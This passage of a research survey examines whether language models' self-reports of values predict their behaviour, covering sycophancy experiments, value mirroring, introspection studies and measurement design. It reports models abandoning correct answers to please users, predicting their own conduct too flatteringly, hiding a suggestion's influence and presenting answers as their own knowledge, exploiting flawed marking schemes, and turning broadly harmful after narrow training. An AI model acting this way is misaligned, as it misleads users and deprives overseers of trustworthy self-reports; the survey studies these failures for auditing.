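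These results don't show which agreement figure is correct. Forcing a choice may be fairly realistic, because an agent that finds a colleague's private file has to open it or leave it alone. But the agent could also stop and ask its user, and a test that forbids this may reveal a preference the model would rarely act on. Answering "depends" may reflect real indifference or a habit of caution learned in training. An audit that reports only one correlation doesn't show how much the result depends on these choices in test design.

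Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in the system prompt before the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and it reduced agreement for the Claude models. The result seems to conflict with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that models adopt strategies they have just been asked about. The results may differ because a single strategy for a single task is easy to follow, while a ranking of 16 values leaves it unclear what to do in a particular dilemma. That explanation fits earlier work that Mahajan and colleagues cite, in which the same method improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

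### When prediction succeeds

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites studies that found persistent gaps between stated values and behaviour, but also several in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in specific settings. The strength of the preference seems to matter. When Mahajan and colleagues let models decline the abstract comparisons but not the dilemmas, agreement was higher in more capable models (0.58 across 16 models). More capable models may have firmer priorities, or may be better at declining when they have none.

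A researcher writing as Tim on the Alignment Forum found a similar pattern with rankings based on chat answers. Each of the 43,960 questions set two values against each other, and an automated grader scored how strongly the answers expressed each value. From these scores, Tim estimated a strength for each of 3,302 values in each model. The sigmoid formula used in reward models converts the difference between two strengths into the probability that one value is favoured over the other.

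These strengths predicted the winner in questions Tim had set aside. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. In a small test of 20 value pairs, the strengths also often predicted behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor, especially when the difference in strength was large. Grok-4 favoured dramatic craft over narrative restraint by 7.10, which implies that dramatic craft would win more than 99.9% of the time on a neutrally worded question. For GPT-4.1 mini the difference was 1.73, which implies about 85%.

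The rankings are based on how the models behaved in conversation, not on how they described themselves. They show that some models have priorities regular enough to predict. A self-report of those priorities couldn't be accurate without that regularity, but the rankings don't show that the models could have reported them.

The rankings also failed on a safety-relevant test. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, expecting it to refuse less often, but this generally made no difference. Tim suggests that training may create something like fixed rules about refusals, which override other values. If so, an accurate value ranking could predict how a model writes a story but be a poor guide to whether it will help with something dangerous.

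Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, directly tested whether models can report the priorities their choices reveal. They asked four models, each in two settings, to choose between two options described by four attributes. For example, one drug might be more effective but less safe than another. From each model's earlier choices, they estimated how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems.

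The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most, and their answer matched the one with the largest estimated influence 61% of the time. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time, but a fair baseline is higher because only some of the attributes favour the chosen option. If two do, a guess between them would be right half the time. The match rate ranged from 36.8% to 85.2% across models, settings and topics, so some models gave quite accurate reports on some problems. Some mismatches may also be errors in the estimated weights, which only approximate what drives a choice.

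More specific questions may help, but they don't guarantee a good prediction. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which Schwartz values they would encourage, discourage or treat neutrally when advising someone in a particular situation. The models then wrote the advice, and another model labelled the values in it. Agreement between the stated values and those labelled in the advice was between 0.44 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the advice lowered the score for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

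Part of this gap arises because a short reply can't promote every value the model would endorse, and the scoring treated an unmentioned value as neutral. A model that says it would encourage both security and benevolence, then gives sound financial advice without mentioning kindness, loses points even though it did nothing contrary to what it said. The scores are better evidence that stated values poorly predict what a reply will emphasise than that models violate their stated values.

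Self-reports seem to predict behaviour best when the question is about a specific behaviour, the model has a firm preference, and the behaviour doesn't change much with the conversation. Sycophancy almost by definition fails the last condition, because it depends on what the user says. This makes it one of the hardest tendencies to predict with a questionnaire, though it is also one of those auditors most want to predict. Even an accurate prediction might not reflect self-knowledge, because in *Strangers to Themselves* a model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour just as well as its answers about itself.

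## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly using only general information about AI assistants. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about these assistants, including how they refuse dangerous requests and flatter their users. A model that behaves like most assistants can describe itself accurately by describing the typical one. Its prediction that it would put honesty before loyalty may be correct only because most assistants would do the same. Two models with different priorities could both give this answer, so it would not help an auditor tell them apart.

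*Strangers to Themselves* tests for this with nine behavioural evaluations and 12 models. The evaluations cover factual knowledge, sycophancy, demographic bias, exploiting a flawed marking scheme, lying under pressure and several kinds of agent behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each count as two of the 12 models, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects. For each subject, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on another option, and the model also predicted this rate. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates means the model can identify the subjects in which it abandons correct answers most often.

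### Taking the model out of the question

When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. More information improved these predictions, but predictions that were not about the model itself did at least as well.

| Who or what the prediction was based on | Information given | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
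| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside analyst, about the model | The same record | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
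| Other models, about themselves | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No questions asked | +0.53 |

The generic-subject control gives the model the same information but replaces "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". If models had special knowledge of themselves, asking about "you" should produce better predictions. When the prompt included the exact items, asking about "you" produced slightly worse predictions, and the 95% interval for the difference rules out an advantage of more than 0.03.

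This control could fail because a model asked about AI agents in general might predict its own behaviour and give that as the answer, as people often do when judging others. Both answers would then contain self-knowledge. To check, the researchers compared each model's predictions about itself with the behaviour of every model in the study. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a much smaller gap than real self-knowledge should have produced.

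The +0.35 for other models' answers is less damaging than it looks because it comes from averaging the answers of several models, which cancels some of their random errors. The +0.24 comes from one model at a time. Comparing +0.27 with +0.25 is fairer because neither number comes from averaged answers.

Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, read a model's record on some conditions and predicted its behaviour on the rest. It did better than the model that had produced the record, but it may just be better at this kind of task. The researchers therefore had six models read their own records and one another's. The models predicted their own behaviour (+0.24) no better than other models' (+0.25).

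A low correlation could also mean that the behaviour was too noisy to predict. Each subject's sycophancy rate came from only 20 questions, so even a perfect predictor would not have matched it exactly. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a predictor could reach, as the square root of the measurement's reliability. For example, a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8, so a correlation of 0.24 is 30% of the ceiling. With the exact items, the models' predictions typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of why the correlations were low.

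There must also be something particular to the model for it to know. The researchers estimated the share of reliable variation that other models' behaviour does not explain as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because the models found the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for one test of whether agents break company policy. Sycophancy was in between. The weak self-predictions on factual knowledge therefore say little about self-knowledge, while those on sycophancy and agents' conduct say more.

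The models may have had a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact items still had a partial correlation of +0.12 with a model's own behaviour, mostly because of demographic bias and sycophancy. Some of this correlation could come from reading the items well, which requires no self-knowledge.

These correlations measure whether a model can predict where it misbehaves more, but not whether it can predict that it misbehaves more than other models do. The study also offers some evidence on the second ability. When the models had only a description, their predicted rates were too low by about as much as the average of other models' predictions, which suggests that the overall level of their predictions was also generic rather than specific to each model.

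None of the evaluations measures a complete set of value priorities. The closest method was to ask the model in how many of 100 situations it would put one named value above another. Predictions based on its answers had a correlation of +0.09 with what the model did.

### How "you" changes the answer

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

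In the sycophancy test, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B in how many of 100 cases it would abandon a correct answer because the user disagreed. It predicted 0 for every subject, so its predictions could not rank the subjects by how often it gave way. In the paper's example, it also predicted 0% for a capable assistant in general, so this denial was not specific to itself.

Showing Llama the exact items raised the correlation between what it said about itself and its behaviour to +0.20. The average behaviour of other models was a better predictor of which subjects would make Llama give way, with a correlation of +0.37, and required no answer from Llama.

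A model's more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On sycophancy, the models' predictions were on average 8 percentage points too low for themselves and 5 points too high for AI agents in general, compared with the same measured rates. On exploiting a flawed marking scheme, their predictions were 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for AI agents in general. The shift of 0.15 is the difference between models' answers about themselves and their answers about AI agents in general, so an auditor cannot correct a self-report by adding it back.

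The two questions may also measure different things. Models often answered "would you" with a policy, saying they would not do it at all, but gave a graded estimate when asked about assistants in general. A values questionnaire has the same ambiguity. "Honesty is important to me" could describe what a model usually does or state what it should do, and only the first can be checked against its behaviour.

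Letting models hide their answers in a list experiment did not help, as the resulting predictions had an average correlation of zero with behaviour across six models and four evaluations. Larger models did not describe themselves more accurately, although the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

### Whether a model can tell when it has followed the user

A model that cannot predict its sycophancy might still recognise it afterwards. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 frontier models report that a user's suggestion changed their answer. Each model answered factual questions with a suggestion in the prompt and stated what information it had relied on. It then answered the same questions without the suggestion.

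The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model rejected it or gave the suggested answer in at least three of those four runs. They left out the cases in between.

Nine of the 11 models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases in which it had made no difference, so its admissions were almost uninformative. GPT-5.5 credited it in 55% of the cases in which it had changed the answer and 23% of those in which it had not. With both kinds of case weighted equally, GPT-5.5 was right 66% of the time, the best result of the 11, compared with 50% for guessing.

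Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models to report more accurately what they had relied on. For the training data, they rewrote only the final statement about this in each model's own responses, to match what happened in the runs without the suggestion. The training raised the balanced score for Qwen3-8B from 49% to 86%.

Much of that score is easy to get. A model would score between 76% and 89% by crediting the suggestion whenever its answer matched, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion has influenced them. It is harder to identify which of the matching answers the model would have given anyway. On this task, training raised Qwen3-8B from 49% to 77%, which still leaves many errors. In 32 of 50 sampled cases where the trained model failed to credit an influential source, it presented the answer as its own knowledge.

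The training also didn't transfer everywhere. Qwen3-8B learned to report the influence of user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and another AI's answers, but barely improved on notes in the system prompt. If a product stores information about a user in the system prompt, a model might learn to report the influence of the user's latest message and still miss the influence of the stored information. A version trained to report influence in its reasoning scored 74% in its reasoning but 50% in its final answer, so a user who saw only the answer would have learned nothing about what influenced it.

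Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect, because a model might be able to infer from the suggestion alone whether it was likely to follow it. Their questions also had short factual answers. Suppose a model favours freedom over tradition in two of four runs with no cue about who is asking, then agrees with a campaigner who favours freedom in a fifth. The study's rule would exclude this case. But a model with no settled priority is probably the most likely to mirror its user, so the rule would exclude many of the cases that matter most for values.

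### Whether the reported state caused the report

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) argues that a self-report counts as evidence for a state only if that state helped produce the report. For example, a recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence about today's weather, even if it happens to be raining. The word "I" in the report must also refer to the system that produced it, rather than to a character in a story the model is continuing.

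To trace where models' statements about their inner lives come from, Šekrst gave 40 items in four blocks to small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The models answered the items at 66 points in their initial training, and OLMo 2 also answered them after each stage of post-training.

| What the block tested | Result for OLMo 2 |
|---|---|
| The next word after phrases such as "As an AI language model, I don't have" | The probability of "feelings" rose from 0.1% to 25% after the first stage of post-training |
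| Ten questions about inner life, each framed in five ways | The final model denied having an inner life in 59% of answers to the plain question, and in 92% when the prompt had already stated that it had none |
| The probability of matched sentences, such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today" | The first-person sentences were slightly more probable before post-training and less probable afterwards |
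| Eight open requests in a chat | The final model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but said that it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines |

Šekrst also searched the training text and found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens that Pythia learned from, but appears about 2,700 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues that taught OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. Removing the hidden markers that signal the start of an assistant's turn eliminated most of the trained self-description.

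The judges in preference training never see a model's internal states, so they would have rewarded a false denial of consciousness as readily as a true one. Šekrst therefore considers a trained denial no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The models tested had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about current assistants, but the argument about judges does not depend on model size.

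Šekrst's standard requires a report to stay the same when the framing changes, even if the prompt assumes the opposite. It also requires either that training did not install the report as the model's default, or that the report changes when researchers alter the state it describes. Researchers must be able to identify that state without relying on the reports, which is very hard for consciousness. It is easier for values in the behavioural sense, because they show up in a model's choices. Researchers can alter those choices through training and check whether the self-reports change too.

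A report can be useful even if it fails the causal condition. Low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the barometer helps predict the storm although neither causes the other. Similarly, training could make a model choose honesty and separately make it say that it values honesty. An auditor could then predict the choice from the statement, as long as nothing changed one without the other. The causal condition matters because further training can do that, and the model may then keep saying that it values honesty after it no longer does.

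### Reports of preferences that training instilled

The best evidence that models' self-descriptions are not purely generic comes from models that learned an unusual tendency and could then describe it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky choices. The examples showed the choices without describing them, yet the models called themselves risk-seeking. They could not have drawn this description from general knowledge about assistants, because the tendency was new.

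Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. A model trained on risky choices described itself correctly in all its answers to questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. A model trained to write insecure code described itself correctly in 82% to 85% of its answers, depending on how much of the network the training could change.

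Adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations, the values it computes as it processes text, reproduced almost all of the effect. The patterns for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and applying one in the other's setting produced correct self-descriptions in at most 22% of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues therefore found a separate effect for each tendency and no general ability of the model to describe itself. A pattern that favours risk might make the model both choose a gamble and answer "risk" without either causing the other, as with the barometer.

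Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested more detailed preferences in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights from −100 to +100 for five features. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and the other features are equal. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height gets 72 − 32 = 40. One that scores 0.5 and 0.1 gets 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth prefers the first flat. The researchers showed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 50 choices per character but never the weights.

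In new sessions, the models that had been trained to have particular preferences reported how heavily they were weighing each feature. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that their choices implied, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 and also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

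This experiment is more relevant to values than most, because a value priority is also a weight that decides between options. It shows that a model can accurately describe its trade-offs in some detail without recalling earlier answers. But the preferences belonged to Macbeth and the other characters, and reporting what a character wants may be easier than reporting what the assistant prioritises, especially if post-training has taught the assistant a standard answer.

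A model can also learn a preference well before it can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. Early in training, the largest model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to report their weights accurately.

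The researchers then tested directly whether a report and a choice share a cause. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the same layer contributed most to both tasks. This is the kind of evidence Šekrst's causal condition requires, although with a similarity of 0.34, much of the process is not shared. The test also covered only simple preferences that the researchers had trained into the models.

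Training can make a behaviour stronger while making a model worse at reporting it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for stating the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The failure seems limited to listing constraints on request, since the model's other self-reports predicted its behaviour better than a classifier applied to its activations did. An auditor who asks a model to list its values could therefore miss priorities that more specific questions would reveal.

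The most safety-relevant evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did, and their ratings fell again after corrective training. This suggests that self-reports can reflect a large change in something close to a model's values. However, a model that has learned to write like a villain might also describe itself as harmful as part of that style.

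After corrective training, the smaller models in that study no longer described themselves as very harmful, but their measured harmfulness remained higher than their ratings implied. A developer who relied on these self-reports to check the training would have concluded too early that it had worked.

### Detecting changes inside the model

Researchers can also test self-reports by changing a model's activations directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it while the model was processing an unrelated prompt. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought" and what the thought was about.

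Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They almost never reported an injection when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In one of Lindsey's examples, the model noticed the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Its report therefore depended on its internal state and could not have come from a general description of AI assistants. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed and often added details that nobody could verify.

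In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. A model may therefore be able to disown words that someone else inserted into its reply. This ability would not expose value mirroring, because the model produces mirrored answers itself.

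*Latent Introspection* (2026) later found a similar effect in Qwen-32B, an open model. The probabilities the model assigned to possible answers reflected the injection, even though it usually answered that there was none. But Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. This limit matters for self-reported values because an auditor needs to know which priority is guiding an answer.

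Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may detect only that something is unusual. They added a condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without intervening on its activations. Four open models often mistook the prompt's effect for an injection, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. But if the same confusion affected values, a model's report would be unreliable evidence of whether a priority came from its training or from the person asking.

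Locating a disturbance may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier reading the activations could also find the sentence, and it was right 37.2% of the time even when the network was untrained. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so success does not imply that a model can inspect the rest of its processing.

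These experiments are also hard to apply to values because an injected concept is present at a particular moment, whereas a value is a pattern across many choices. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that such a pattern may not be represented anywhere while the model writes a single answer, in which case the model would have nothing to detect. It could still imagine a choice and report what it would do. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models could. But the model would imagine the choice in the context of the current conversation. If the user has just praised tradition, the model may correctly predict that it would choose tradition, and report the mirrored value as its own.

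## Separating mirrored from stable values by experiment

To test which of a model's values are mirrored, a researcher can vary who is asking and measure how much the answers change. Asking the model which of its values are mirrored won't settle the question.

### Opposed askers and a default prompt

The basic experiment puts every question to the model in three separate sessions: with a left-wing asker, with a right-wing asker, and with a default prompt. The question and the answer options stay the same. If the results are Y_L, Y_R and Y_N, three quantities summarise them:

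- centre: S = (Y_L + Y_R) / 2
- mirroring: M = (Y_R − Y_L) / 2
- default offset: D = Y_N − S

The centre estimates where the answers would be if the two askers' influences cancelled out. M is the average distance an asker moves the answers, and D is the distance between the default answers and the centre.

Suppose a model's answers are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 89% of questions when the asker is progressive, 28% when the asker is conservative and 73% under the default prompt. These illustrative figures lie within the ranges that Törnberg and Schimmel found. Then S = 58.5%, M = −30.5 percentage points and D = +14.5 points. M is negative because the share of Democratic-leaning answers falls when the asker is conservative. An audit that used only the default prompt would report 73%, although the centre, S, is much closer to 50%.

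M is worth calculating for each question before averaging, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A model that moves 30 points towards the asker on half the questions and 30 points away on the other half has an average M of zero, even though its answers depend heavily on who asks.

### The same results in log-odds

The centre also depends on the scale. The log-odds of a share p, ln(p / (1 − p)), are zero at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%.

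| | Percentages | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive asker | 89% | +2.09 |
| Default prompt | 73% | +0.99 |
| Conservative asker | 28% | −0.94 |
| Centre, S | 58.5% | +0.57, or about 64% |
| Mirroring, M | −30.5 points | −1.52 |
| Default offset, D | +14.5 points | +0.42 |

The centre rises to about 64%, only 9 points below the default, because a change near the end of the scale is larger in log-odds than the same percentage-point change in the middle. Going from 89% to 94% adds 0.66, while going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20. The move from 73% to 89% therefore has more weight than it did in percentage points.

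One reason to prefer log-odds is that, in the idealised account of preference training, a reward for agreement multiplies the odds of agreeing by a fixed factor, which shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. But that account concerns the probability of one answer, whereas these shares cover many questions. If a model always answers a given question the same way, its probabilities are 0 and 1, so the log-odds are infinite. Percentage points are easier to interpret because they show how many answers would differ for a user. A conclusion is weak if it holds on only one of the two scales.

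### What the calculation assumes

Suppose the model has an underlying lean V. A progressive asker adds a to it, a conservative asker subtracts b, and the default prompt adds d because it also implies a certain kind of asker. The midpoint between the answers to the progressive and conservative askers is then V + (a − b) / 2, which equals V only if the two cues are equally strong.

The experiment gives three results but has four unknowns: the model's underlying lean, the effect of each of the two cues, and the effect of the default prompt. The results in the example fit a lean of 58.5%, two cues of 30.5 points each, and a default prompt that adds 14.5 points. They fit equally well with a lean of 73%, cues of 16 and 45 points, and a neutral default prompt. Part of the default lean is accommodation to an implied asker under the first explanation, but none of it is under the second. Running the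 same three conditions thousands more times would not show which explanation is right.

Nobody knows how to write a neutral prompt that would separate a model's mirrored values from its stable ones. Researchers can instead test prompts from several ordinary users and report the range of results, which is more honest than treating one user as the neutral baseline.

Progressive and conservative cues may also shift answers by different amounts because of a ceiling, where answers near one end of the scale have little room to move further. Testing mild and strong versions of each cue helps detect this. A ceiling is likely if the strong progressive cue moves answers barely further than the mild one, while the strong conservative cue moves them much further than its mild version. Using log-odds reduces the problem but can't recover a shift that the scale had no room to record.

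M needs fewer assumptions than S. Its magnitude is (a + b) / 2, which is 30.5 points under both accounts of the example, and it does not depend on the default prompt. Opposed askers therefore give much better evidence of how far a model's answers move than of what the model would answer with nobody to please. M can still include shifts that occur because the model is following an implied instruction, so the cue should describe the asker without requesting an answer from that person's point of view.

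### When the model and the asker already agree

If a campaigner for drug legalisation asks a model about freedom and tradition, and the model puts freedom first, the answer fits a stable priority and mirroring equally well. Buchan (2026) gives a similarly ambiguous example in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better than films. If only that user had been tested, this would have looked like sycophancy. But the model disagreed about as often with a user who preferred films, so it seems to have favoured books regardless of who asked.

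On seven of Buchan's 25 topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, averaging 93%. If it agrees with cat lovers and dog lovers at that average rate, it favours cats 93% of the time with cat lovers and 7% with dog lovers. The centre is then 50% and M is 43 points in size. For books and films, M is close to zero.

Buchan's prompt asked for a yes or no, so a habit of saying yes could also produce agreement with both sides. The model agreed with false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time, so it doesn't always say yes, but it might do so when it has no firm answer. Asking "cats or dogs?" after the user gives an opinion would distinguish a habit of saying yes from mirroring. The prompt also told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation, which may have encouraged agreement.

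### Many askers, wordings and sessions

Testing with two askers and one wording gives limited evidence that a value is stable. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the experiment by estimating how much each condition, such as the asker or the wording, contributes to the variance in scores.

In the invented data below, a model rates the importance of four values from 0 to 10. A religious-school teacher and a campaigner each ask for the ratings in two wordings, and each cell gives the ratings from two sessions.

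| Value | Teacher, wording A | Teacher, wording B | Campaigner, wording A | Campaigner, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 9, 9 | 7, 7 | 9, 9 | 7, 7 |
| Self-direction | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 7, 9 | 7, 9 |
| Tradition | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Power | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The four values average 8, 6, 4 and 2, with an overall mean of 5. Their squared distances from that mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance between the values is 5. The asker shifts self-direction and tradition by 2 points in either direction and does not affect the other two, which gives a variance of (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2. The same calculation gives 0.5 each for wording and sessions, bringing the total variance to 8.

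| Source of variance | All four values | Self-direction and tradition only |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between values | 62.5% | 17% |
| Effect of the asker on particular values | 25% | 67% |
| Effect of the wording on particular values | 6.25% | 0% |
| Differences between sessions | 6.25% | 17% |

Taken together, the values look fairly stable. But most of the lasting difference comes from benevolence and power, which nobody was likely to confuse. The model's order for self-direction and tradition reverses with the asker, and an auditor who reported only the overall 62.5% would miss it. (A real analysis would also correct the shares for sampling error, which is considerable with two askers.)

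The same variances predict how reliable an average would be under another design. For a profile averaged over several askers, wordings and sessions, the generalisability coefficient here is

G = 5 / (5 + 2/askers + 0.5/wordings + 0.5/(askers × wordings × sessions))

With one asker, one wording and one session, G is 0.625. A thousand sessions with the same asker and wording raise it only to 0.67, because repeating sessions does not reduce the asker's effect. Ten askers and ten wordings, with one session for each combination, raise it to 0.95.

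That 0.95 means that the researcher has a precise estimate of the model's average profile. It does not make the model's values stable, because the campaigner and the teacher still get opposite answers. A claim about stability should therefore use the figure for a single asker, wording and session, since that is what a user encounters.

### How large the share should be

The theory doesn't set a threshold for stability. Researchers in ordinary testing often require a coefficient of 0.70 for research and 0.80 for decisions about an individual case. For a single asker and wording, 80% is a reasonable minimum for calling a priority stable. The invented model's preference for benevolence over power meets this minimum, at 90%, but its preference for self-direction over tradition falls far below it.

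Even if lasting differences between values account for 80% of the variation in a model's ratings, the remaining 20% could all be mirroring, so the share due to the asker needs to be reported separately. The raw differences also matter. If a model rates every value 7 every time, it has no lasting differences to detect, and their share of the variation can't show how stable its ratings are.

The result also depends on the conditions a researcher chooses. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying generalisability theory to ratings by language models, warns that a paraphrase that changes the property being measured is a different instrument, not another prompt. For example, asking how important tradition is to society does not paraphrase a question about the model's own priorities. The askers should also resemble the people the claim is about, because ten committed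 partisans will produce a larger asker share than ten typical users.

The tutorial also distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the scores, from absolute error, which includes shifts that move every score up or down. A wording that adds one point to every score doesn't change their ranking but can lift a model above a pass mark.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging over more questions, wordings and repeats reduces the random error they contribute, but not the error from choices that stay fixed throughout, such as the scoring method. To find out how much the results depend on such a choice, a researcher has to vary it.

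### What happens when the instrument changes

Hung (2026) applied this kind of split to real preferences in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Hung used five instruments to ask eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to their welfare, such as shutdown, criticism and human oversight. One instrument was a forced choice, and another asked the model to predict its own forced choice. Two increased the stated drawback of an option until the model stopped choosing it, one in numbers and the other in words. The fifth asked how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. The main analysis covers only the five models that gave enough usable answers, which excludes Claude.

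Models differed in how they ordered the outcomes, but 87.6% of that model-specific variance changed with the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the average was 27.8%. The full design had a coefficient of 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient to only 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516.

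Similar instruments agreed with each other. The forced choice and the prediction of that choice correlated at 0.99, and the two cost scales at 0.86. But the forced choice correlated with the cost scales at only 0.01 and −0.29. An auditor who added a self-prediction to a forced choice would therefore gain almost no new evidence, despite the high correlation. The negative result deserves some caution, because Hung had to write the favourable wording for one of the cost scales and could not fully rule out a scoring error.

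Human oversight was the only outcome with a coefficient above 0.80 (0.894). Hung's figures imply that this coefficient would fall to about 0.36 with one instrument and one run. Four outcomes, including memory between conversations and leaving a distressing conversation, had a coefficient of zero.

The coefficient measures differences between models, so it would also have been close to zero if all five had firmly wanted to leave distressing conversations. The 87.6% has the same limitation. When the preferences shared by all five models are included, Hung's variances imply that about 30% of the repeatable variation in one model's scores persists when the instrument changes. That is more than 12.4%, but still too little to support a claim about the model that doesn't name the instrument. The study did not vary the asker, so some of that 30% could be mirroring of the default asker.

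A model's answers can also vary little without reflecting stable values. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 small open models personality questionnaires while varying the assigned persona and four aspects of the prompt that should not matter. For many items, the irrelevant changes explained more of the variation in answers than the persona did. The smallest Llama model barely reacted to some of these changes, which the researchers attribute to a failure to process that part of the prompt. A model that fails to process a sentence about the user would appear stable for the same reason. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the same prompt in another session and asking it to describe the user.

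### Hiding the user's view

A user's view can't influence a model that never sees it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model can get the same result by ignoring the view or imagining not knowing it. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, and had the model choose a side. The model always saw both parties' accounts in full, and only the order of the accounts and the labels showing which side was the user's changed.

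Both models supported the same party more when that party was the user, by 9.34 in log-odds for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B. M is half of each difference, or 4.67 and 8.05. For GPT-4.1, a shift of 4.67 from even odds would give the user about a 99% chance of winning the model's support.

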